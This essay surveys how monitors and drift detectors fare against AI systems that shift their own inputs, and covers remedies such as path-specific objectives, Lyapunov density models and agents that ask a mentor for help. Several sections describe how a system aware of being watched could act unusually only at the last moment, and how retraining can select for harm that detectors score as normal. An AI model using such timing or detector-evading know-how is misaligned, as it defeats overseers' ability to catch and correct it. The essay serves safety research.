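An anomaly score also can't show which goal a system is pursuing. In the CoinRun experiments, a coin in an unusual place might well raise the score, but it would do so whether the agent then collected the coin or ran past it.

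### Separating the model's effect from outside change

Detectors for data streams, like monitors for agents, can show that recent data differ from earlier data, but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular detectors on simulated streams in which each prediction affected what came next. ADWIN, which tracks the data themselves, usually detected the change, but it would have raised the same alarm for a change from outside. DDM, which raises an alarm when the model's error rate rises, failed in every test because the feedback made the model's predictions come true, so the error rate didn't go up.

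They propose a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which works like a controlled experiment:

1. Set the deployed model aside, for some or all of the stream, and predict by a fixed pattern. In the simplest version, predict class 1 whenever a chosen feature is positive and class 0 whenever it is negative, whatever the right answer is.
2. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, swap the two predictions. Keep swapping at the end of every trial.
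3. In each trial, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100. Record how much more or less common each class became where the pattern predicted it correctly, and do the same where the pattern got it wrong.
4. After all the trials, run a statistical test on whether these two sets of changes differ. If they do, the predictions are influencing the data.

An invented bank shows why the swapping matters. Suppose approving one kind of applicant attracts more of the same kind, while a recession independently raises the share of low-income applicants by 2 percentage points per trial. The effect of approvals is 4 points:

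| Trial | Who gets approved | Effect of approvals on low-income share | Effect of recession | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-income applicants | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | Low-income applicants | +4 | +2 | +6 |

Over both trials the low-income share rises by 4 points, and a drift detector that compared only the end with the beginning could not show whether the bank had caused it. The swap separates the bank's effect from the recession's. The recession pushes in the same direction in both trials, so it accounts for the average change of +2 points. The effect of the approvals reverses with the pattern, so its size is half the difference between the two changes, which is 4 points. The approvals had the stronger effect in each trial, but their effects cancelled across the two, so the whole net rise came from the recession.

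The published method tests whether an effect exists but doesn't estimate its size. In simulations of 100,000 cases with a trial length of 1,000, it worked well when feedback was strong. In one set of runs, where correct predictions made similar cases rarer, it detected the feedback in all runs at a strength of 0.01, in half of them at 0.001 and in 4% at 0.0001. It also falsely detected feedback in 10% of the runs that had none. Across all the experiments, the false-detection rate ranged from 0 to 20%. The test's significance level was set at 1%, so its assumptions evidently didn't hold exactly, though Gower-Winter and colleagues call the false-detection rate low.

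Sudden outside changes did little damage unless they happened more often than the trials did. Slow outside changes are riskier than the results suggest. If a cluster of cases drifts by chance from one block of the pattern into the other during a trial, it looks like feedback, and it can also hide real feedback. Longer trials give feedback more time to build up, but they also make this kind of drift more likely.

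The most serious problem arises when the deployed model keeps handling part of the stream. With a simple model that predicted by the sign of the feature, detection fell from 100% to 58% when the model handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. The model's steady predictions soon pushed the data as far as they would go, so there was no further shift to detect. The same is true of the hospital that withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. Once its retrained model has settled, there is no drift left to attribute, even though the model is still causing patients' deaths.

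No real dataset has a known amount of such feedback, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added simulated feedback to three existing datasets. The method was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan data, except when feedback was very weak. On the credit card fraud data, it found no feedback at any strength, because only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent.

The method also requires an operator to give wrong predictions on purpose. That may be tolerable for a news feed, but a hospital can't send high-risk patients home on alternate weeks to find out whether its forecasts matter. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that such settings need a different method. Even a clear positive result shows only that people respond to the pattern's predictions within a trial. Estimating how much of last year's drift the deployed model caused would require a comparison with what happened to similar people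 without the model.

### The mirrored camera

Some shifts don't change the inputs. In the mirrored-camera example from Wibowo and colleagues, the agent now usually starts on the right instead of the left, but the starting images still show "left" as often as before. A detector that compares only those images with the reference data can't detect this shift, whichever score it uses.

A detector that also uses the agent's actions would do better. Suppose the agent is against the right-hand wall, but the mirrored image shows it on the left, so it tries to cross the room by moving right. It hits the wall, and the next image still shows it on the left. In the reference data, moving right from the left led to an image of the right side, so the next-state error is large.

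The alarm still wouldn't show what had changed. In a symmetrical room, the record of images and commands would be identical if the camera were fine and somebody had instead swapped the wires that move the agent left and right. The agent would still start on the left 70% of the time and the image would show "left", but when it tried to move right, it would run into the left-hand wall. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five sources of change: where the agent starts, how it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how it is rewarded. They call identifying the source from the data an open problem. In their own experiments, they knew the source because they had made the change themselves. In this example, an operator could find it with a position sensor that doesn't depend on the camera.

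## Whether input anomaly detection comes too late

An operator who can't tell what caused an unusual input might still stop the system in time. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, an online discussion, gives the example of a robot that leaves its factory through the exit door. Daylight, open sky and buildings are unlike anything in its training, so a network that has learned to compress and restore factory scenes restores them badly. The large error makes the control system switch to a simpler controller, which brings the robot to a controlled stop.

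This works because a robot that has only just stepped outside has done no harm yet. Other systems may cause harm on the way to the unusual state, and an alarm triggered by that state would then come too late.

### The argument and where it comes from

For a system that shifts its own inputs, the argument has four premises:

1. The harmful state is unlike the detector's reference data.
2. The system's own actions bring that state about.
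3. The detector scores a state only once the system has observed it.
4. By then the harm is done, or nobody can stop it any more.

If all four are true, the alarm can't prevent the harm. Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its file server, and the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records. It then reads a listing of an empty folder, which resembles nothing in the reference data. The detector raises an alarm immediately, but the records are already gone.

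The worry about timing is closely tied to the "treacherous turn", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes his objection to the natural safety plan of watching an AI in a closed test environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. A sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals would also behave well there in order to be released.

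An exchange on Krueger's page of short forum posts connects this idea to ADS. One participant held that if a system behaves well in training and defects in deployment, a distributional shift explains the difference, since the system couldn't escape before and now can. The other had in mind a system that breaks out during training. Before it does, the only changes are that the system gets smarter and perhaps covertly influences its surroundings. A shift occurs once the system starts to carry out its plan, but the system causes it, and the developers never decided to deploy anything.

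If a system's inputs change only after it has begun to carry out a plan, an input anomaly detector can't raise an alarm before the plan begins. Whether that is too late depends on how long the plan takes and what can still be undone, so the argument has to be tested against particular systems.

### Harmful states that look ordinary

In many cases of ADS, the harmful state looks like the reference data, as with the cancer patients who no longer get radiotherapy and the easy sentences that reach the translation program. The detector then never raises an alarm, which is worse than raising one late. Using these cases to reject the argument that detection comes too late therefore leads to a more pessimistic conclusion about input monitors.

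A state that looks strange to a person may also score as normal. One popular family of detectors relies on the uncertainty or internal features of a classifier trained only on familiar data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier can't be expected to recognise unfamiliar data, and that there is no simple fix. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel a picture of something else, because it needed to learn only what separates the two animals, not what sets both apart from everything else.

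Lily Zhang gives a more general limit in slides on anomaly detection. Without assumptions about what the abnormal data look like, no method can guarantee better results than random guessing, because every useful detector gives low anomaly scores to some inputs and the abnormal data could consist entirely of those. A particular detector may still do well on the faults that occur, but an operator who relies on it is assuming something about how the system will go wrong.

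A detector can also miss a slow shift if the operator keeps updating its reference data. Suppose the mean of one input drifts upwards by 0.001 standard deviations per step, and the detector compares each new value with the average of the last 200. That average lags about 100 steps behind, so the gap between the data and the reference stays at about 0.1 standard deviations. A detector that flags the 5% most extreme values, high or low, would flag about 5.1% of them, even after 10,000 steps, when the mean has moved ten standard deviations. With the reference data from launch, it would flag 17% after 1,000 steps and over half after 2,000.

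The same could happen to an agent. In a scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a future system called Agent-0 has long-term memory so that it can learn about new research topics for months. The memory also changes how it tends to behave. Sometimes Agent-0 deliberately revises its values after thinking about moral philosophy, and sometimes it notices that its attitude to a topic such as democracy has changed and isn't sure why. If an operator refreshed the reference data from Agent-0's recent conversations, each change would become part of the standard for judging the next one. The scenario is imaginary, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is.

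Operators have good reason to refit the detector on recent inputs, since after a year most alarms against the launch data may be caused by seasonal changes or a growing audience. They could compare new inputs with recent data to catch sudden changes and with the launch data to catch slow ones, but somebody would still have to work out which slow changes the system had caused.

### What changes when the system is the cause

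An input monitor can also be late to detect shifts the system didn't cause. If a crash predictor was trained on summer data, the alarm for the first snow comes after the snow has started to fall. The argument therefore needs a reason why late detection is worse when the system causes the shift itself.

Input anomaly detection may come too late, one reason being that a system's outputs may do harm before any input changes. For example, by the time a recommender's readers start to behave differently, they have already seen the headlines that angered them.

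Another reason is that training can favour behaviour that avoids the alarm. A natural shift, such as snowfall, doesn't depend on what a detector scores as normal. But a learner that gains from a shift and loses reward whenever the alarm goes off scores best by causing the shift without raising the alarm. In much this way, the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained moved to a subtler harm under a filter, even though the filter checked whole conversations. An input monitor checks only inputs, which leaves more room for harm to go unnoticed.

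Developers can create this pressure without meaning to. They may naturally respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that caused the alarm. If they do this repeatedly and keep whichever version doesn't set off the detector, they select for systems that no longer misbehave, but possibly also for systems that misbehave in ways the detector scores as normal. The detector can't distinguish between the two, so each round of retraining makes the absence of alarms weaker evidence of safety.

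The system's role in bringing about the harmful state makes an alarm on its inputs less reliable, but it also lets the operator look for problems earlier, in the system's outputs. The operator can inspect a recommendation before it reaches a reader, or a command before it reaches the file server. Switching off a recommender also removes the cause of the shift, even if some of its effects remain. An operator can do neither when snow shifts the inputs of a crash predictor.

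### Signs on the way to the harmful state

A plain input monitor does score a state only once the system has observed it. But the system usually passes through other states before it reaches a harmful one, and those can be unusual too. The drifting car's camera shows the lane marking too close to one side before it shows the ditch. The agent on the file server may first have opened folders unrelated to its task.

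Such signs may be too weak to trigger an alarm when each step is small. Each of the car's images differs only slightly from the one before, so a threshold on single images may miss the shift until the car is nearly off the road. A test that adds up small deviations over many steps can detect the shift earlier, though it still takes time.

An operator can also run the check earlier, by scoring the action that a system proposes or the state that a model predicts will follow. The command to delete the customer records is visible before it runs, and the prediction "this folder will be empty" can be scored just as the empty folder would be. The premise is then false for that monitor, since it no longer has to wait for the state. But scoring predicted states adds a source of error, because the model learned from familiar data and its predictions are least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that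 matter most. Unusual actions may also be hard to detect. The state-and-action detector had weak results in Mittag and colleagues' tests, though those tests used only injected faults.

The treacherous turn is the hardest case for this reply. A careless system leaves a trail because it has no reason to hide one, but a system that understood it was being watched could do nothing unusual until it could carry out its plan in a few steps. The first odd input would then come just before it finished, so the system would partly control how much warning an operator gets.

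No experiment has established how often systems would have both the ability and the motive to do this. Nothing suggests that the recommenders and chatbots covered so far wait for an opportunity, and their shifts build up over many outputs. The argument is therefore most persuasive for capable agents that plan, and weaker for the systems with the most evidence of ADS.

### Harm that can be undone

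If harm happens all at once, as with the deleted records, it is already done by the time of the alarm. But a hospital that withholds a useful treatment harms patients one at a time. If the policy kills one patient a week and somebody notices after ten weeks, the alarm is too late for ten people but in time for everyone after them. Without the alarm, the policy would kill 52 people in a year. A faster monitor would reduce the number of deaths before the alarm.

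Some harms can also be reversed. An agent that has bought the wrong stocks can sell them, perhaps at a loss. A feed that narrowed its readers' interests can start showing them other things. But switching the system off may not be enough, since a follow list on X keeps the changes the algorithm caused.

To reverse a shift, an operator also has to know what things were like before. A site that has replaced its launch data with last month's has no record of its readers' earlier tastes and can't detect how they have changed. Even with that record, readers who have come to enjoy a narrower feed may not want to go back.

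A sudden shift is therefore easier to notice than a slow one but usually leaves less time to respond, sometimes almost none. Which of these matters more depends on the size of each effect.

### Detection delay against lead time

Detection delay is the time from the start of a shift to the alarm. Lead time is the time from the first detectable departure to harm that nobody can prevent or undo any longer. If a shift is sudden and detectable from the outset, both start at the same moment, and an alarm helps only if

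detection delay + response time < lead time

Response time is easy to forget because tests of detectors measure only the alarm. Suppose a car reaches the ditch four seconds after it begins to drift, and its monitor raises the alarm after half a second. If the alarm triggers automatic braking that takes two seconds, the car stops with a second and a half to spare. If the same alarm instead alerts a passenger who is reading and needs six seconds to take the wheel, the car goes into the ditch before the passenger can steer.

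An organisation's response also includes finding out that its own system is the cause. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were likely responsible. These dates show how long the attribution took, but not whether any input monitor was involved.

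A cumulative-sum test, a standard way to detect a lasting change in a stream of readings, shows how the delay depends on the size of the shift. It works as follows:

1. Express each new reading as its distance from the reference average, in standard deviations.
2. Add it to a running total and subtract an allowance, which is half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
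4. If the total passes a threshold, raise the alarm.

Suppose an operator wants to detect a shift of one standard deviation and tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average. The allowance is then 0.5 and the threshold is about 7.4. Before the shift, the readings average zero, so the total tends to fall by 0.5 a step and keeps returning to zero. After the shift, the readings average one, so the total rises by 0.5 a step and passes the threshold after about 15 steps.

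For smaller shifts the total rises more slowly, and the threshold has to be higher because chance fluctuations matter more. The figures below are approximations from a formula by the statistician David Siegmund, and they assume independent readings that follow a bell curve. All four tests have the same false-alarm rate.

| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Allowance | Threshold | Average steps to the alarm |
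|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 13.1 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 21.9 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 38.9 | 600 |

With a lead time of 100 steps, the test detects a shift of one standard deviation with about 85 steps to spare, and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation about 500 steps too late. It detects a shift of half a standard deviation in time on average, but too late to help if the response takes 60 steps.

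A rougher estimate of the detection delay is the natural logarithm of 10,000 divided by half the square of the shift. This gives 18 steps for the largest shift in the table and about 1,840 for the smallest. It considerably overstates the delay for small shifts because it assumes a higher threshold than the false-alarm rate requires. With a lead time of 100 steps, though, it leads to the same conclusions, that detection comes in time for the largest shift and too late for the smallest.

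Each row of the table favors the test by assuming that the operator guessed the size of the shift correctly. A test set up for a shift of one standard deviation would take about 2,800 steps to react to a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

If the operator lowered the threshold enough to cut the average delay for the smallest shift to about 93 steps, there would be a false alarm about every 200 steps. A team that investigated every alarm would spend most of its time on false ones, and would probably begin to ignore the alarms.

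### Counting in observations or in days

The table gives the delay as a number of readings, but harm usually depends on how much time passes. A news site with a million readers who each visit once a day receives about 700 visits a minute. If every reader shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, 600 visits would be enough to detect it, which is less than a minute of traffic. Tastes change over weeks or months, so detection delay isn't the obstacle for such a site.

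A test this sensitive also detects unrelated changes. Suppose only 2% of readers shift, by a full standard deviation each, like the easily swayed minority in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The average then moves by 0.02 standard deviations. The test would detect this within about 3,600 visits, or five minutes. But a holiday weekend or a big news story could easily move the average by more, so an early alarm would be weak evidence that the system had caused the shift.

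If the operator monitors each reader separately, a shift of one standard deviation in a single reader takes about 15 visits to detect, or about two weeks at one visit a day. But with a million readers and one false alarm per 10,000 visits, the site would get around 100 false alarms a day. The operator can reduce these by requiring more evidence, but detection then takes longer. Whether detection within a few weeks is soon enough for a reader who is being drawn into something harmful depends on the harm, and can't be determined from the detector alone.

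An agent working on a single task may take only 50 steps, too few for a test that needs 150 observations, and the operator can't pool observations from similar agents unless it runs many copies. Input monitoring is therefore late for agents in a way it isn't for large recommenders. An agent's monitor has to react to large departures from normal inputs within a few steps, or check the agent's actions before they run.

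### Whether an alarm makes an agent safer

The rule about lead time assumes that the alarm goes off for harmful shifts. Most tests of detectors check whether it goes off for unfamiliar shifts, which is easier. Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024) studied this gap in reinforcement learning in *Can you trust your Agent?* They observe that when a situation differs a lot from training, current agents fail silently, producing actions without signaling that they are uncertain. Other researchers had proposed out-of-distribution detection as a remedy, but nobody had fully worked out how a detector contributes to the safety of the whole system.

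Haider and colleagues derived several definitions of an "unknown" event and compared different detectors experimentally. They found it difficult in practice to distinguish harmless unusual events from potentially unsafe ones. They also found that standard evaluations can lead to misleading conclusions, depending on which definition they use.

For example, suppose an agent meets 100 unfamiliar situations, 10 of them dangerous, and its detector flags 85 of the harmless ones and 5 of the dangerous ones. If "unknown" means unfamiliar, the detector catches 90 of 100 unknowns, which looks excellent. If it means unfamiliar and dangerous, the detector catches only 5 of 10, and 85 of its 90 alarms are for situations the agent would have handled well.

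Those 85 alarms may cause harm. For the factory robot, a controlled stop delays work by a few minutes. A car that stops on a motorway because of an unfamiliar billboard may cause a crash that it would have avoided by driving on. The system's safety therefore depends on what the fallback does in each situation, which a detection score doesn't measure.

Given these results, someone who replies that a detector can be fast enough still has to show that its alarms pick out the dangerous states. If most alarms concern harmless events, even fast ones don't give the operator a usable warning, because the alarm that matters looks like the others.

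### The shift as a symptom

Another objection is that the whole discussion of timing focuses on the wrong thing, because the danger comes from how a system reasons and distributional shift only follows from it. Humans became dangerous to other species through skills and goals that developed in their ancestral environment, and they then changed their surroundings. A biologist who monitored those surroundings for anomalies would have been studying a consequence of those skills and goals.

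A model might similarly stay in one training environment and grow more capable until it realises that it could now act against its developers. Its inputs on that day would be the same as on the day before. The objection therefore implies that an input anomaly detector would miss this moment entirely, not just flag it late.

Such a failure can still be classed as distributional shift, but the label doesn't help a monitor decide what to look for, because almost everything in deployment differs from training in some way and very little of it is dangerous. The argument for the label is that if the system had met the situation in training, it would have misbehaved there and the developers might have noticed. That is nearly true by definition, since any catastrophe that didn't happen in training takes place under conditions that training didn't include.

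But the objection is weaker for ordinary systems. A recommender that shifts its readers' tastes doesn't need to reason about doing so, and the drifting car reaches the edge of the road because its errors accumulate. In these cases there is no hidden plan to find, and the shift is a large part of the harm. An operator who ignored the inputs and looked only for dangerous reasoning would miss these cases.

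For systems that do plan, the objection is a reason to monitor the reasoning directly. Filan (2023) interviewed the researcher Mark Xu about one approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for strange events inside a neural network. The hope is that such events will warn of a treacherous turn even if nobody knows exactly what bad behaviour would look like. In principle, such a monitor could raise an alarm while the system is still working out what to do, earlier than any monitor on the resulting inputs could.

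It would also share several of the difficulties described above. An unusual internal event needn't be harmful, and relating unusualness to harm is among the core problems that Filan and Xu discuss. The choice of reference data also matters. If a system has covertly pursued its own objective throughout training, as in the exchange on Krueger's page, the monitor will have learned to treat the activity behind that behaviour as normal. The monitor might still react when the system switches from hiding to acting, provided that the system's internal activity changes too.

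Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors of this kind on language models deliberately given odd habits, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

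## Ways to prevent or limit the shift before it happens

If no detector is reliable enough for high-stakes uses, developers have to make harmful shifts less likely or keep them reversible. They can change what the system optimises, restrict its actions, have it stop in unfamiliar situations, or keep a safe state to return to. Methods that act later allow more of the shift to happen first.

### Taking the incentive out of the objective

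Myopic training hides the incentive to change later inputs by ignoring every later effect, including those developers want, such as a reader coming back because the articles are good. Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective method, the path-specific objective, which counts an action's effect on reward along some causal paths and leaves out those that run through a "delicate" part of the world.

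A state is delicate if it is subtle, meaning designers can't easily write a good reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A reader's political beliefs are a likely example. A market price can be delicate because a trading program that deliberately moved it might be breaking the law. The code that computes a system's reward can be delicate because a system that changed the code might also remove the punishment for changing it.

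An invented recommender shows how the method works. A reader visits a site and may come back once. The first article affects the total number of clicks along three paths:

- first article → first click
- first article → loyalty → second visit → second click
- first article → preferences → second click

Farquhar and colleagues consider it acceptable for a recommender to earn loyalty with a good service, but not to try to influence preferences. Developers who accept that view leave out any reward an article earns by changing the reader's preferences. They score each article as if the reader's preferences on a second visit were those that would have followed if the recommender had taken some default action.

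Suppose the site can first show a reader a gardening tip, a long gardening guide or an inflammatory political article. On the second visit, a reader whose tastes haven't changed clicks the best article 60% of the time. The political article makes the reader so keen on politics that, if they return, they click the next political article 90% of the time.

| First article | First click | Chance of return | Score with all paths | Score without the preference path |
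|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening tip | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Gardening guide | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Political article | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

A myopic recommender shows the tip, which gets the most clicks now. A recommender that plans over both visits shows the political article, and one with the path-specific objective shows the guide. The last one still plans ahead, but its objective doesn't reward changing what the reader likes.

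The developers have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how preferences would develop under a policy the developers trust, which resembles Carroll and colleagues' forecasts of preference shifts. If that is too hard, developers can use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences at their present value. The default must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

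In a second example from the paper, the delicate state is a person's position. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way. It also has no reason to help the person out, because its objective gives no value to where they are.

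### What the path-specific objective leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. They held readers' preferences at a default value whenever population-based training (PBT) compared the recommenders. All three kinds of default reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced the drift at first because it slowed learning, but by the end it had increased the drift. It also made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows readers the same topics more often.

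Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change preferences doesn't prevent such side effects. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a reader who is most interested in content that also happens to be radicalising. A recommender would show it to get the click, even with no incentive to radicalise anyone.

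The method also leaves intact every path to reward that developers didn't cut. The experiment treated loyalty as an acceptable path, and loyalty drifted as much as before, so a recommender could still gain by driving away unpredictable readers. Developers could cut that path too, but each cut also removes some useful planning. In the invented example, only the first click would then distinguish the articles, and the recommender would go back to the gardening tip.

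Developers need a correct causal diagram and a way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult when that state consists of beliefs or tastes. Even then, experiments can't measure most path-specific effects that unfold over several steps. For instance, a reader's loyalty affects later clicks directly, but it also affects preferences because loyal readers see more articles. To calculate the objective, developers need the reader's loyalty after seeing the article for one path, and what it would have been under the default for the other. Nobody can observe one reader in both conditions, so developers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

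### Keeping the system where it can stay on familiar ground

Developers can also keep the objective and restrict the system's actions. Forbidding actions that are rare in the training data can fail, because a common action can lead to a situation where every later action is rare. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) scores an action by how well the system can stay in familiar situations afterwards.

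The name comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function gives each state an "energy" that a controller can always keep from rising. Kang and colleagues replace energy with unfamiliarity. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows. The score G is defined by a recursion:

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of γ G(f(s, a), a′) }

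The first term is the unfamiliarity of the current step. The second is the score of the best next action a′, multiplied by a discount γ. When γ is 1, G is the worst unfamiliarity the system will encounter if it always chooses the most familiar continuation.

Suppose a self-driving car can take one of two roads. Many drivers in its training data turned onto road A, so that turn has a density of 0.3. But road A has since become a dead end, and every continuation now leads onto a gravel track with a density of 0.01. Fewer drivers turned onto road B, which has a density of 0.1, but the car can stay at that density indefinitely. The developers want the density never to fall below 0.05, which corresponds to a score of 3.00.

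| Road | Unfamiliarity now | Worst unfamiliarity later | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| B | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A plain density threshold permits both roads and would even rank A above B. The limit on G rules out A.

Kang and colleagues show that for any planning horizon, there is a dataset on which a plain density threshold fails, even if the planner has a perfect model of the world. In their example, moving right earns reward and stays in familiar states for exactly as many steps as the planner looks ahead. After the first step right, the data contain no examples of turning back, so the agent has to keep going until it reaches states the data don't cover. With the limit on G, it would have gone left and stayed in familiar states.

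How much room the limit leaves depends on the data. Kang and colleagues computed G for a simple system that spirals outward if nobody controls it. With data from random actions, the system could stay in the densest region only very close to the centre. With data from a controller that kept bringing the system back, it could stay in most of that region. Similarly, the car would have more places where it could safely be if the recordings came from a driver who drifts and corrects than if they came from one who never drifts.

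### The guarantee and the experiments

Kang and colleagues prove that if a system's first action satisfies the limit, it will always have a next action that does too, so it can stay above the chosen density forever. The proof assumes that the present state and action fully determine the next state, and that G is correct. The guarantee doesn't cover a system that starts in a familiar state but outside the limit, because it may already be unable to avoid leaving the data.

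In practice, developers have to learn G from recorded transitions, which introduces errors. Kang and colleagues bound the effect of these errors, but with a discount below 1, their guarantee weakens over longer horizons. The discount can also bring back some of the short-sightedness. With γ at 0.9 and the gravel track five steps away instead of one, road A would score about 2.72, which is within the limit.

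They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the blood sugar of a simulated patient. In each case, a controller planned ahead with a learned model of the world. They compared the limit on G with a plain density threshold, a limit on how much several learned models may disagree, and no constraint. The limit on G gave the best results on all three tasks, and the unconstrained controller rarely succeeded. Each result comes from five random seeds.

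The threshold matters a lot. With a loose one the robot fell over, and with a very strict one it stood still, which kept it in familiar states but didn't accomplish the task. The main comparison used each method's best threshold, which an operator can't know without trial runs. The limit on G also did best when Kang and colleagues added up the results over a range of thresholds, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from choosing the threshold in hindsight.

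None of these tasks involves people whose tastes change. For a recommender, f would have to describe how readers respond to an article, and their response varies by chance and builds up over months. The method also limits unfamiliarity rather than harm, so a recommender could narrow its readers' interests entirely through states that occur often in the data.

Recent work on robots applies a similar recursion to failure, which is closer to harm. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next, and trains a classifier to recognise failures from the network's internal states. *When World Models Lie* (2026) writes the recursion as V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }, where z is an internal state, z′ is the state that follows action a, and l(z) is a safety margin that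 is negative for failures. If V is below zero, the robot will fail whatever it does. A filter can let an ordinary controller act while V stays above a threshold and substitute the safest action otherwise.

Such a filter could reject a harmful state even if it looks familiar, but only if developers have examples of that kind of failure. It also inherits the world model's mistakes, a problem that *When World Models Lie* addresses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with failures in unfamiliar situations and cites Kang and colleagues. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) uses Lyapunov density models directly to filter the trajectories an agent imagines when it adapts after training.

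### Asking for help

Training data sometimes don't determine what a system should do. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only ever worked on a clear surface. If somebody leaves a vase there, the robot's training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. More caution about rare actions would not help the robot find out which, but a person could tell it.

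Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this works. At each step, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, or irreparable harm, and the agent never observes that chance. The goal is for the agent to be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

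They first prove that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the inputs fall into 10,000 regions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help in any other. The agent takes a million steps and may ask 1,000 times, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 regions. About 450,000 of its actions will be wrong. If each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the chance of avoiding them all is about one in 77,000.

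The guarantee therefore depends on some regularity in the world. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help when its current state is more than a set distance from every state where the mentor has shown it the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help.

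That result compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, which is a weak standard for a system that changes its own inputs. An agent that had led itself into a hopeless position would look as good as the mentor, since nobody could do well from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes their own choices from there. It proves that the average gap in reward per step still goes to zero, and so does the rate of asking, even if some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

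The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The mentor is safe. The agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor, so a mentor who causes catastrophes teaches it to cause them.
- An action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, should carry about the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot.
- The agent can measure exactly how similar two states are. Plaut calls this unrealistic.
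- The mentor decides according to some rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn.
- The mentor answers before the agent has to act.

The number of questions may also be large. For states with n features, the upper bound on questions grows as the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, an agent that takes a million steps could ask up to about 32,000 times if n is 1, and about 530,000 times if n is 10. A real agent might need far fewer questions, but a guarantee that allows them on half of all steps gives an operator little assurance.

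The distance rule can catch slow shifts because the agent compares its situation only with states that the mentor has judged. A slow drift eventually takes the agent far enough from those states that it asks the mentor, whereas a detector whose operator keeps refreshing its reference data accepts each small change as normal. The mentor then sees where the drift has led, but may still approve it if nothing tells them what the situation was like before.

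### Whether agents ask at the right time

In Plaut's experiments on CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several established detection methods did no better than asking for help at random at the start. The two best methods were simple. One asked whenever the agent gave a low probability to its most likely action, and the other asked with a fixed probability at each step. The second worked only because running past the coin does no harm, so the agent could wait until it had spent a long time without success. The mentor was of limited use because the agent rarely knew when it needed help.

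An agent without a mentor can quit a task. In a 2025 study that Plaut describes, Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 language models that they could quit, and listed when to do so, for example if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On 144 tool-use tasks, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. A shorter prompt that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. Another language model gave the scores. The study didn't test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the reminder to be careful may explain part of the gain.

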